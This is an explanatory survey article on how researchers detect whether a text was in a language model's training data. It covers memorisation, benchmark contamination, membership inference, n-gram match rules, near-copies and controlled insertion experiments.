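# Pretraining data exposure: memorisation, data contamination and membership inference in language models

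## What do memorisation, contamination and membership inference have in common?

Pretraining data exposure is the problem of finding out whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) gave the problem this name. The training data, or corpus, of a large model can run to trillions of words and word fragments, and most developers do not publish it. Authors want to know whether a company used their books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, most of them over training. People who design tests for models want to know whether the test questions were in the corpus, because a high score proves little if they were. Anyone whose phone number has leaked onto the web has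 reason to wonder whether a model will repeat it.

Researchers have mostly studied these three problems in separate literatures. Work on memorisation concerns what a trained model retains about a specific training text. Work on data contamination concerns evaluation material in the training data. Membership inference is the attempt to judge from the model alone whether a text was a "member" of its training corpus.

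### Tokens, likelihood and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step takes a batch of text, measures the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. Generating text requires a separate rule for choosing the next token. The rule either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

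The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Such products shrink fast. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only about 0.5% as a whole, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying. The log-likelihood of a text of n tokens is

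log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and dividing this sum by n gives the log-likelihood per token, in units called nats if the logarithm is the natural one. For the 50-token passage it is ln 0.9, or about −0.105. The closer the figure is to zero, the less surprising the text is to the model.

Many of the tests that outsiders run on a model start from this number, but it depends on both how ordinary a text is and whether the model trained on it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) observed that any decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" less surprising than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Separating the two effects requires a comparison, ideally with the counterfactual model, which is the same model trained in the same way without the text.

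OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has released, was trained in the usual sequence of stages. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of this sequence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. Pretraining used 4 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 50 billion more, in 23,852 updates of about two million tokens each, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fell steadily to zero. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

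A text can enter at any of these stages, so the word "pretraining" in the survey's title is too narrow. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) explains that pretraining generally runs over each text once. Fine-tuning usually runs several times over a far smaller set, which makes its data easier to detect.

### One case of each problem

Memorisation has no universally accepted definition, according to a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. A clear example comes from Cooper and colleagues, who gave Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and, using non-random decoding, got a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The copy was 99.2% similar to the original by simple measures of textual similarity, and most of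 the differences were formatting or American spelling. Getting a training text out of a model in this way is called extraction, and chance cannot explain a match of this length.

The same work also suggests that Harry Potter is not typical. Across 200 books and 14 models, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, as far as this method could detect. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama's training data, but Lemley and Cooper could not extract it. Prompted with its opening sentences, the model wrote a different story in a similar voice that still named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

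SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers widely used to report progress in coding, illustrates contamination. Its tasks are software bugs from open-source projects that a model must fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, for certain tasks, every leading model the company tested could reproduce either the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Some tests also check for things that the task description omits, so a model that trained on the original fix has information that others lack. OpenAI found such models more likely to succeed, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much a model "was exposed to the benchmark" during training.

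Membership inference is the oldest of the three as a formal problem. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace it to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an adversary could tell from a database's published summary statistics whether it included a given person's genome. Shokri and colleagues later applied the idea to machine learning. More recently, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media to test whether OpenAI's models recognised text from behind the publisher's paywall. They measured AUC, the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.82 on the paywalled text, while the much smaller GPT-4o Mini did not recognise the books. This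 is indirect evidence that GPT-4o was trained on the paywalled text, and only OpenAI could check it against the corpus.

### The case for one question

The first reason to treat the three together is that outsiders studying any of them usually lack access to the training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked up the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data. Anyone with the corpus can check for contamination or membership by searching it for matching text. Without it, a benchmark designer worried about contamination and a novelist who wants to know whether a book was used both have to look for traces in the model.

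Research on all three topics also involves looking for evidence of whether training adjusted a model's weights on a particular text. On this basis, Tong and colleagues argue that contamination and membership inference share the goal of determining whether a specific data point exists in the corpus. They say earlier surveys treated membership inference as a minor part of the contamination problem, whereas their survey gives the two equal standing.

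Shi and colleagues used one detector, Min-K%, to study copyrighted books, benchmark contamination and unlearning in a single paper. The detector averages the log-likelihood of a text's least likely tokens. They first ran it on excerpts from 100 copyrighted books against a version of GPT-3, and in nearly 90% of the books it marked more than half of the excerpts as training data. They called the marked share of a book its "contamination rate", applying a term from benchmark research to a copyright question. They then mixed 200 examples from each of four evaluation datasets into a small corpus and continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it. The detector separated the inserted examples from held-out ones with an average AUC of 0.86. Finally, they audited a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Among roughly 1,000 passages from the first four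 books, the detector picked out 188 on which this model scored much like the original, and some of the model's continuations of those passages were still close to the books' text.

It is unclear how much this proves. The book test set its cut-off score using 50 books that ChatGPT was already known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, so it may partly have separated old books from new ones. The benchmark test had a known right answer, but its corpus held only 27 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a real pretraining corpus. The three uses show that people with different complaints use the same tool. Whether they are asking the same question depends on what exposure means, which the survey defines formally.

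### The survey's definitions

Tong and colleagues take their central formula from Fu and colleagues, who wrote it for contamination, and replace "contaminated" with "exposed". Let M be a model, D_M its training data and x a text. Let b(x, x′) be a function that returns 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 otherwise. Then

f(M, x) = 1 if some x′ in D_M satisfies b(x, x′) = 1, and f(M, x) = 0 if none does.

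A text with f = 1 is exposed. A dataset D is partly exposed if f = 1 for at least one of its items, and fully exposed if f = 1 for all of them. The survey adds a score for the cases in between:

PDE(D, M) = (the sum of f(M, x) over all x in D) ÷ (the number of items in D).

If 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions match something in the training data, then PDE = 30/1,000 = 0.03, and the benchmark is partly exposed. A single match (0.001) or 999 matches (0.999) would also make it partly exposed, so the score is more useful than the label. A benchmark of only the 30 matching questions would be fully exposed, with a score of 1.

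### What the definitions leave out

The formula depends on the model M only through D_M, so the model's weights, size and training method make no difference. It gives two models trained on the same corpus equal exposure to every text and an equal score on every benchmark, whatever each retained.

Models trained on the same text can memorise it to very different degrees. Cooper and colleagues took a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a book Meta used to train its LLaMA 1 models, and computed the probability that each model would continue the first part with the exact words of the second. All of the models had memorised the passage by the paper's criterion, but the probability varied, and was highest for the 30-billion-parameter model, at about 35%. Carlini and colleagues had earlier trained two much smaller models to near-identical accuracy under different settings, with the same random phrase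 inserted in the data of both. The two differed widely in how strongly they memorised the phrase, and under one of the settings nine copies were enough for the researchers to extract it.

The forgetting audit shows the limits of the formula more clearly. If the Harry Potter books were in Llama 2's corpus, f = 1 for those books, even after someone trains the model to suppress them. An audit of forgetting therefore tests what the weights still hold, which is memorisation, rather than exposure. The other two uses of Min-K% concern the corpus.

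The survey uses memorisation to connect the literatures on contamination and membership inference, although memorisation does not appear in its formulas. According to the survey, contamination causes a model to memorise instead of generalise, which inflates its score, and a membership test poses a privacy risk especially when the model has memorised something sensitive. This connection is plausible and gives the unified view most of its appeal, because a single trace in the weights would explain both the higher score and the successful test.

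Fu and colleagues ran several membership tests on pretraining data from two families of open models, and the results were close to guessing. They suspect that pretraining teaches a model the general distribution of its data more than individual items. They add that a model might learn the patterns of a benchmark and score artificially well on it without memorising any particular question. If so, contamination can inflate scores even when membership tests fail to detect it, and memorisation of single items cannot be the only link between exposure and higher scores. That part of the argument is conjecture, but it means that each link between exposure, retention, scores and detection needs its own evidence.

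The formula also gives f = 1 whether the corpus contains one matching text or ten thousand, although the number of copies strongly affects the model. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers into OLMo 2's mid-training between one and 32 times, the rise in the papers' log-likelihood was nearly proportional to the number of copies. Timing also matters. Documents from the first 4,000 updates had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Unless b is defined to do so, the definitions also don't distinguish training data that held only a benchmark question from data that held the question with its answer. The survey's description of contamination covers "input and/or labels", but including the answer can make a large difference to a test score.

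These gaps help explain why the word "exposure" has several meanings. Banaei and colleagues count each insertion of a document as one exposure, so a document inserted four times has four. OpenAI writes of the degree to which a model was exposed to a benchmark. Elsewhere, the word describes a model revealing private data to a user. Without a qualifier, "exposure" is best used for the presence of a text in the training data, under a stated matching rule, and the number of times it appears.

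The most confusing rival is a technical one. Carlini and colleagues introduced an "exposure metric" for random strings, or canaries, that researchers plant in training data on purpose:

exposure metric = log₂|R| − log₂(rank),

where R is the set of strings that could have been planted and the rank is the planted string's position when the model's probabilities put the whole set in order. For a random nine-digit number there are a billion candidates, so the metric tops out at about 30, when the model finds the planted number the likeliest of all. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, notes that it averages about 1 if the model has memorised nothing. It remains in use: *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to secret codes in fine-tuning data.

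This metric describes the model and the survey's score describes the corpus, so one can be high when the other is negligible. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Canaries that made up about one in a billion of the training sequences had negligible values on the metric. By the survey's definition, those canaries were exposed, with f = 1, just like the canary that was inserted 10,000 times and reached a value of 10 on the metric.

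The survey pairs membership inference with single items and contamination with whole datasets. But Fu and colleagues, from whom the formulas come, say contamination occurs at both levels, and they treat membership inference as the usual name for detecting it in a single item. Most of the detection methods in the 50 papers they reviewed apply at either level.

The O'Reilly study shows how the labels overlap. Its method, DE-COP, gives a model a multiple-choice question with an original passage and paraphrases of it as the options, and treats a preference for the original as a sign that the model was trained on it. Rosenblat and colleagues call this a membership inference attack. Fu and colleagues list it as a contamination detector that works only on whole datasets, because a model can pick the right option for a single item by luck. Shi and colleagues, however, judged benchmark examples one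 by one in their contamination experiment. Banaei and colleagues distinguish between questions about a document and questions about a collection, but count both as membership inference. Whether a test covers one item or a whole collection is independent of the reason for running it, but the survey's scheme ties the two together.

Neither paper specifies the function b, which determines whether two texts count as the same. The simplest definition would call x exposed when x itself is in D_M. Fu and colleagues introduced b because developers remove duplicates, filter and mask their data before training, so the version in the corpus often differs slightly from the one a researcher holds. Some researchers also want to count paraphrases. Fu and colleagues therefore let each researcher choose b, and the choice can change the score a lot. Suppose the 30 matches in the 1,000-question benchmark came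 from a rule that requires a shared run of 13 words. Requiring the whole question word for word might give 12 matches, and accepting paraphrases might give 80. The score for the same benchmark and corpus would then be 0.012, 0.03 or 0.08, and each would be correct under its own b.

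## When does a text count as part of the training data?

The function b in the survey's formula is a match rule, and every claim about exposure depends on such a rule. Exact match requires the whole text to appear word for word, which is too strict for most purposes, because a long document with a single changed date no longer matches.

Most researchers compare n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition in which a text x is a member of a dataset D if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in D. If n equals the length of x, this requires an exact match. Smaller values of n allow shorter overlaps, and at n = 1 almost any text is a member of any large corpus.

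### The rules in use

Model developers mostly look for test questions in their training data by checking for matching text. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, list the rules used for several well-known models. The developers of GPT-3 flagged a question if it shared a run of 13 words with the corpus. Google flagged a question for PaLM if at least 70% of its 8-word runs appeared in the corpus. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for shared strings of 50 characters. According to Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, it checked three randomly chosen strings from each question.

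Under Meta's rule for Llama 2, a token counts as contaminated if it lies in a run of more than ten tokens that the question and the corpus share, and up to four positions in the run may differ. A question's contamination level is the share of its tokens that meet this test. For Llama 3, Meta shortened the run to eight tokens. It also tried different cut-offs for the share and looked for the one associated with the largest gain in score. This makes the definition of exposure depend on one of its effects, so a developer who picks the cut-off at which matching questions gain the most will tend to report the largest gain that the data allow.

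Researchers who study membership inference have the opposite need: texts that the model certainly did not train on. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, released a benchmark for this called MIMIR. A later benchmark, by Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, uses the training data of the open OLMo 2 models. For each candidate text it computes

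η = (13-grams of the text that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all 13-grams of the text)

and keeps the text as a non-member only if η is below 20%. MIMIR used runs of the same length with a limit of 80%, so a text could share three quarters of its 13-grams with the training data and still pass as unseen. A text that fails either filter does not thereby become a member. The researchers simply leave it out.

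### Searching an open corpus

Computing η requires looking up thousands of short runs in trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that makes this practical with a suffix array. The engine treats the corpus as one long array of tokens and lists every position in it, ordered by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary orders words. All occurrences of a given run are therefore next to one another in the list. To count them, the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with the run, by repeatedly halving the search range, and calculates the number of entries from their positions. For a list of 1.4 trillion entries, each search needs about 40 halvings.

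The index takes seven bytes per token: two for the token and five for its place in the ordering. The engine's developers indexed four open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 35 terabytes at that rate. On the 1.4 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus, the engine took under 20 milliseconds on average to count how often a run of tokens occurs.

Such searches find many accidental overlaps between ordinary text and a large corpus. Duan and colleagues searched the training portion of the Pile, an open training corpus, for 7-word runs from texts that its makers had held out. On average they found 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia articles, 41.0% of those from biomedical papers and 76.9% of those from code on GitHub. Stock phrases, quotations, licences and standard code account for much of this kind of repetition. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues applied their 20% limit to candidates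 from arXiv and from a collection of mathematical proofs and code, it excluded all of them.

Strict filters can make membership tests look better than they are. Duan and colleagues found that discarding held-out texts with more than 20% overlap raised the AUC of the simplest test on Wikipedia from 0.516 to 0.666 against the same model. The remaining non-members were those least like the training data, so the test could partly succeed by recognising unusual text. They therefore advise against such filtering. Shi, Xiang and colleagues filter anyway, but choose members that resemble the remaining non-members in vocabulary and, where they can, in date and quality. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model, could not tell the two groups apart (its AUC stayed within 0.02 of 0.5). This answers the objection for vocabulary, but the remaining texts are still an unusual sample of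 what people write.

### One passage under seven rules

Suppose that a benchmark contains this invented question:

*A baker fills nine trays with twelve rolls each. She sells seventy rolls before noon and gives eight to a neighbour. How many rolls are left when the shop closes?*

It has 30 words, and therefore 23 runs of eight words and 18 runs of 13. Suppose also that the corpus holds an edited copy in which "She" has become "He". Another corpus holds a copy that keeps "She" but has "buns" wherever the question has "rolls". If each word counts as one token, the rules give these verdicts:

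| Match rule | "She" becomes "He" | "rolls" becomes "buns" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage, word for word | No match | No match |
| Any shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | Match: 111 characters | Match: 55 characters |
| Any shared run of 8 tokens (the run length for Llama 3) | Match: 20 words | Match: 10 words |
| Any shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | Match: 20 words | No match |
| At least 70% of 8-word runs (PaLM) | No match: 65% | No match: 13% |
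| At least 80% of 13-word runs (MIMIR) | No match: 44% | No match: 0% |
| At least 20% of 13-word runs (OLMo-Detect) | Match: 44% | No match: 0% |

The one-word edit breaks the ten 13-word runs that include the tenth word, leaving eight of the 18 runs (44%) intact. That share falls between the limits of the two membership benchmarks, so MIMIR would accept the question as a non-member and OLMo-Detect would exclude it. The "buns" copy poses the same problem with the same answer, but it keeps none of the 13-word runs.

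GPT-4's rule is certain to match both copies if someone checks every string. The question contains 113 strings of 50 characters, of which the "He" copy shares 62 and the "buns" copy shares six. Checking three strings at random would match the "He" copy about 91% of the time and the "buns" copy about 15% of the time, so the result depends partly on which strings are drawn.

### Partial copies that add up

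Under all of these rules, as under the survey's formula, x counts as part of the training data only if some single text in the corpus is close enough to it. Copies that are not close enough individually give f = 0, no matter how many there are. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a passage from such copies.

The researchers generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and assigned half of them to training by coin flip. They inserted each chosen passage into a public-domain book, along with nine altered versions of it. They then continued pretraining a small open model on these books, in a single pass, and measured how well a membership test separated the inserted passages from the others. They also trained models on between one and ten exact copies, which let them convert the result for altered copies into the number of exact copies that would have produced the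 same AUC. From this they calculated ρ, the value of a single altered copy, which is 1 if the copy contributes as much as an exact one and 0 if it contributes nothing.

With ten of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 across four models from different developers, so two such copies increased memorisation more than one exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, ρ was still 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting a random token after every 20 left it at 0.83 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers' main test model. Reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs had a larger effect, lowering ρ to about 0.53. The researchers call a model's ability to assemble a passage from similar ones "mosaic memory".

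They then estimated the number of near-copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose makers had already cut the original data almost in half by removing near-duplicate documents. An index of exact runs can't find near-copies directly, and comparing every pair of passages would take too long, so the researchers picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times, scanned 5% of the corpus for similar ones and scaled up the counts. Each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits, a range in which ρ was at least 0.6. If the value of copies adds up at that scale as it did with nine, these near-copies are worth at least 2,400 exact ones, more than the 1,000 exact copies actually in the corpus. The sample consists of heavily repeated text, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template, so it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary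 paragraph has near-copies.

Many developers also delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Under an approximation of that rule, each passage still had an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens, which is closer to the practice for benchmarks, left thousands of near-copies at larger edit distances with a ρ of 0.2 or more.

### Rewording, translation and changed formats

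Near-copies share most of their tokens, but paraphrases may share few. Shilov and colleagues had three other models paraphrase their passages and measured ρ again. It was 0.13 for the paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, 0.21 for those by Mistral 7B and 0.34 for those by GPT-4o. ρ was higher for paraphrases that kept more of the original wording, which shared on average 7.7, 15.5 and 29.4 four-token runs with the original, respectively. Meaning had a small effect at most. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a ρ of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random replacements. The models tested were small and the experiment continued their pretraining instead of starting from scratch, so larger models might retain more of the meaning.

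On this evidence, a paraphrase in the corpus matters little to whether the model has memorised the original wording. It does matter to a benchmark designer, because a model that trained on the "buns" question and its answer has seen the problem, whatever its wording. Ravaut and colleagues describe two ways of finding such cases in an open corpus. The first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flags pairs above a chosen similarity, which was 80% for the Open-Platypus dataset. The second, by Yang and colleagues, uses embeddings only to find the nearest candidates and then asks GPT-4 whether any is too close to the test question. It caught more rephrased questions than earlier methods.

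Both methods replace an arbitrary run length with a judgement that is harder to check. Two different arithmetic problems about bakers may have very similar embeddings, while two versions of one programming exercise may not look alike. Still, these methods have an advantage for code, since two functions can have the same logic and almost no text in common.

A translated test set is the extreme case. A German version of the bakery question shares no run of words with the English one, so the two don't match under any rule in the table. If memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens, training on the German text should also do little to raise the likelihood of the English one, but it could still teach the model the answer. Whether the English question counts as part of the training data therefore depends on whether we define the question as a string of words or as a problem to solve.

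Differences in format cause problems even when the wording is unchanged. Many scientific papers exist both as LaTeX source, with typesetting commands and formulas written as code, and as a PDF, from which software extracts text with broken lines and garbled equations. Banaei and colleagues inserted one document from each of many matched pairs into OLMo 2's mid-training. In one group of pairs, the inserted paper was in LaTeX form and the other was in PDF form. This comparison failed because a model trained on neither paper already separated the two forms with an AUC of 0.84.

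The researchers then scored both papers of each pair in the same form, using the 271 pairs with usable data, and the untrained model's AUC fell to about 0.5. Training on a paper's LaTeX text raised the likelihood of its PDF text only 0.35 times as much as it raised that of the LaTeX text. This estimate is uncertain (0.10 to 0.53), and the analysis was not part of the original plan. It suggests that an author who tests a model with a PDF may find only about a third of the trace that the LaTeX source left. Random capital letters are a smaller change, which leaves a text readable but gives it quite different tokens. Liu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on many such versions of a text could often complete the normal one.

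Whether a test detects a training text also depends on how closely the auditor's copy matches the version used in training. Duan and colleagues took texts that had been in training and changed a few tokens before testing them. A reference-based test, set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine non-members, flagged fewer than 1% of training texts in which a single token had been replaced with a random one. The model gives a random token a low probability, which hides the effect of training on the rest of the text. So although a model can learn a text from near-copies in the corpus, an auditor who tests a near-copy of a training text can wrongly conclude that the text is new.

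### Which rule for which purpose

Privacy concerns the facts a text reveals, however they are worded. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a leaked product launch date does the same damage whether it reads "Launching product in Q2, 2025" or "Q2 2025 release". A phone number takes up only a few tokens, so a 13-word rule cannot match it by itself. Ntumba (2026) summarises the mosaic research for Imperial College London in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, and imagines colleagues who ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite slides and draft talking points about one confidential project. Each prompt would pass a filter for exact duplicates. The experiments support this worry to the extent that the prompts repeat the same wording, but much less if they share only a subject. A privacy rule should still match too much rather than too little,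 because a missed match leaves a person's data in the corpus.

Copyright mainly protects wording, not the facts it conveys, so rules based on shared runs of text suit copyright questions better. These rules need to ignore differences of format, since a novel is the same work whether it appears as a web page or an e-book. They also need to require that a fairly long run or a large share of the text matches, because a famous quotation in the corpus does not show that the book it comes from was there.

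Some authors might instead plant copyright traps, which are unique artificial passages that a publisher hides many times in its own pages so that a later test on a model can detect them. Deleting exact repeats would remove such traps, so *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), the first version of the mosaic research, proposed varying each copy slightly. A membership test reached an AUC of 0.59 with one copy of a 100-token trap in the fine-tuning data, 0.90 with ten exact copies, and 0.87 with ten copies that each had four tokens changed. If the changes are evenly spaced, the copies seldom share a run of 50 tokens, so a filter set at that length would usually leave them in place. Under an exact-match rule, the trap would count as appearing once in the corpus, although the model had in effect trained on it many times.

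For benchmarks, the rule has to check whether the training data contains the question and its answer, because shared runs of words can mislead in both directions. The 13-word rule misses the "buns" copy. But GPT-3's developers found that it flagged almost all of some reading tests built on Wikipedia, such as SQuAD 2.0, as contaminated. These tests quote a passage and ask about it, so the passage matches any corpus that includes Wikipedia, whether or not the corpus contains the questions.

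Using the loosest rule for everything would mean discarding a large share of the training data. Liu and colleagues tried several rules for removing text that overlapped with a set of memorised 50-token passages from a corpus of 33.6 billion tokens. Deleting only exact copies removed about 0.05% of the corpus, deleting anything that shared a run of ten tokens removed 1.6%, and deleting anything that shared a run of five tokens removed 31%. Even then, a model retrained on the remaining text could complete about 1% of the passages word for word.

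No single match rule can serve all of these purposes, so every claim of exposure has to state the rule it uses. A usable statement would name the unit (words, tokens or characters), the length of the run, the share that must match, any changes to case or format before the comparison, and the corpus searched. When a rule requires only one shared run, a text that shares a 13-word run with the corpus also shares an eight-word run, so a benchmark's designers could report its exposure score at several lengths. Counting near-copies alongside exact ones would cover part of what the yes-or-no formula leaves out.

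Liu and colleagues think better measures of similarity will not be enough to decide whether a text counts as part of the training data. Someone who cuts a text into fragments, or scatters random words through thousands of copies, has used the text to make the data. Information from it reaches the model even if no fragment matches under the chosen rule. On their view, membership depends partly on how people prepared the training data, which a search of the finished corpus cannot recover.

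## What trace does training on a text leave in the model?

Extraction, benchmark contamination and membership inference all depend on how large a trace training on a text leaves in the model. If it leaves none, nobody can extract the text, the model's benchmark scores don't change, and no membership test can succeed. Measuring the trace requires comparing the model with a counterfactual model trained without the text. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the difference in how well the two models predict the text. Ordinary training produces only one of them, but researchers who control the training can estimate the difference by inserting randomly chosen texts and leaving comparable ones out.

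Two recent experiments did this on a large scale. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents into the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, personal details and test questions to a corpus, each in a known number of copies, and trained a family of models on it from scratch.

### One copy of a document

The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from before and after mid-training, along with the random seed that fixes the data order. Banaei and colleagues started from the earlier checkpoint and repeated mid-training with the same 4,096-token chunks in the same order, but replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks with their own documents. The institute's finished model serves as the counterfactual, since its training differed only in those chunks and in some technical details of how the computers ran.

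To create a fair comparison group, the researchers collected arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, sorted them by length and by how well the starting model predicted them, and paired neighbours in the sorted list. They then randomly chose one document from each of the 7,814 pairs to include in the training data. To ensure that most of the documents were new to the model, they searched about 9 terabytes of OLMo 2's training data and replaced 156 candidates that shared a run of 40 or more words with it.

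They call the change in a document's log-likelihood per token its gain:

gain(d) = L_with(d) − L_without(d),

where L_with comes from the model that trained on the inserted documents and L_without from the counterfactual model. The within-pair contrast is the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its held-out partner. Its average over many pairs estimates what inserting a document does to the likelihood of that document, because any shift that affects both partners alike cancels out.

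In 4,832 of the pairs, the documents were new to the model and the inserted one went in only once. The contrast in these pairs averaged +0.0221 nats per token, so one copy made each token about 2.2% more probable on average (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022), which would raise a probability of 20% to about 20.4%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The researchers also reversed the signs of the contrasts at random 100,000 times, simulating other outcomes of the coin tosses, and never got an average as large as the real one. The effect was similar across sources, at about +0.018 for Wikipedia pages, +0.023 for arXiv papers and +0.025 for StackExchange posts.

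A change as small as 0.0221 nats per token adds up to 22.1 nats over a 1,000-token document. Since e^22.1 is about four billion, the inserted document has become about four billion times more likely relative to its partner, which sounds like proof that the model trained on it.

The contrast varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token, which is larger than its average. In a pair one standard deviation below the average, the contrast is −0.0088, which over 1,000 tokens favours the held-out document by a factor of about 6,600. A pair one standard deviation above the average favours the inserted document by a factor of about 10²³. Very large ratios are normal for texts of this length and also arise without insertion, since the gains of the held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286. Even with the counterfactual model to compare against, a threshold that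 wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

Testing a longer document has limited benefit because it averages out chance variation in individual tokens, which the researchers estimate accounts for only 17% of the variance between pairs, and 9% for arXiv papers. Random differences between two runs of the same recipe explain about 12%. Most of the rest seems to come from the inserted documents as a group, which shifted the model's predictions on other texts unevenly.

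### Spillover to similar documents

The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, although neither model had trained on them. This is larger than the effect of insertion, measured by the within-pair contrast, which was 0.0232 for arXiv papers. An inserted arXiv paper gained roughly 0.065 in total, and nearly two thirds of that gain would have occurred even if the coin flip had assigned the paper to the held-out set. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

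The most likely cause of the shift is that arXiv papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. A model that trains on thousands of extra research papers gets better at predicting research papers in general. The evidence for this is incomplete, because among the smaller sources the size of the shift did not follow the number of inserted tokens. The two runs also used different numbers of processors and different software for part of the computation, which may have contributed. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the shift, since two of the institute's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that the researchers had not inserted.

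Wei and colleagues found the same effect in their Hubble models, which gave held-out biographies a higher likelihood if they had trained on other biographies written to the same template. One of their test sets, ELLie, contains many items that share a first sentence, and random assignment had put some of these in the training data and left others out. Models trained on the inserted items answered more than half of the held-out ones correctly, while models trained without any answered almost none. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to measure the effect of copies.

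Under the survey's formula, f = 0 for the held-out arXiv papers, yet their likelihood rose by more than training on one copy of a paper adds. A rise in likelihood can therefore mean that the model trained on a text or only on texts like it. This spillover gives some support to Fu and colleagues' conjecture that a model could learn the patterns of a benchmark without memorising any particular question, although a higher likelihood does not guarantee a higher score. To separate the two effects, an author who compared two versions of a model on a single paper would need similar papers that neither version had trained on.

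The experiment measures the joint effect of inserting 7,814 documents, not the effect of inserting one on its own. The researchers also placed every document at the start of a training chunk, which matches how they later scored it and may make the trace easier to find. The trace of a document that lands in the middle of a chunk during ordinary training could look fainter.

### The number of copies

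Banaei and colleagues duplicated some arXiv papers, using about 100 pairs at each level up to 16 copies and 40 pairs at 32 copies. The last column gives the contrast as the average increase in a token's probability.

| Copies | Average contrast (nats per token) | Increase in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0232 | 2.3% |
| 2 | +0.0396 | 4.0% |
| 4 | +0.0802 | 8.4% |
| 8 | +0.1593 | 17% |
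| 16 | +0.3281 | 39% |
| 32 | +0.7258 | 107% |

Doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the contrast. A power-law fit gave an exponent of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.04. With 32 copies, the average token became about twice as probable. The contrast must eventually level off, because the log-likelihood per token cannot rise above zero, but it had not done so at 32 copies.

Bunching the copies made little difference. Four copies inside a window of 1% of the stage gave a contrast of +0.0757, against +0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole stage. Earlier training on the same text also reduced the effect only slightly. Another copy of a Wikipedia page already in the training data added 0.0164, nearly as much as the first copy of a new page.

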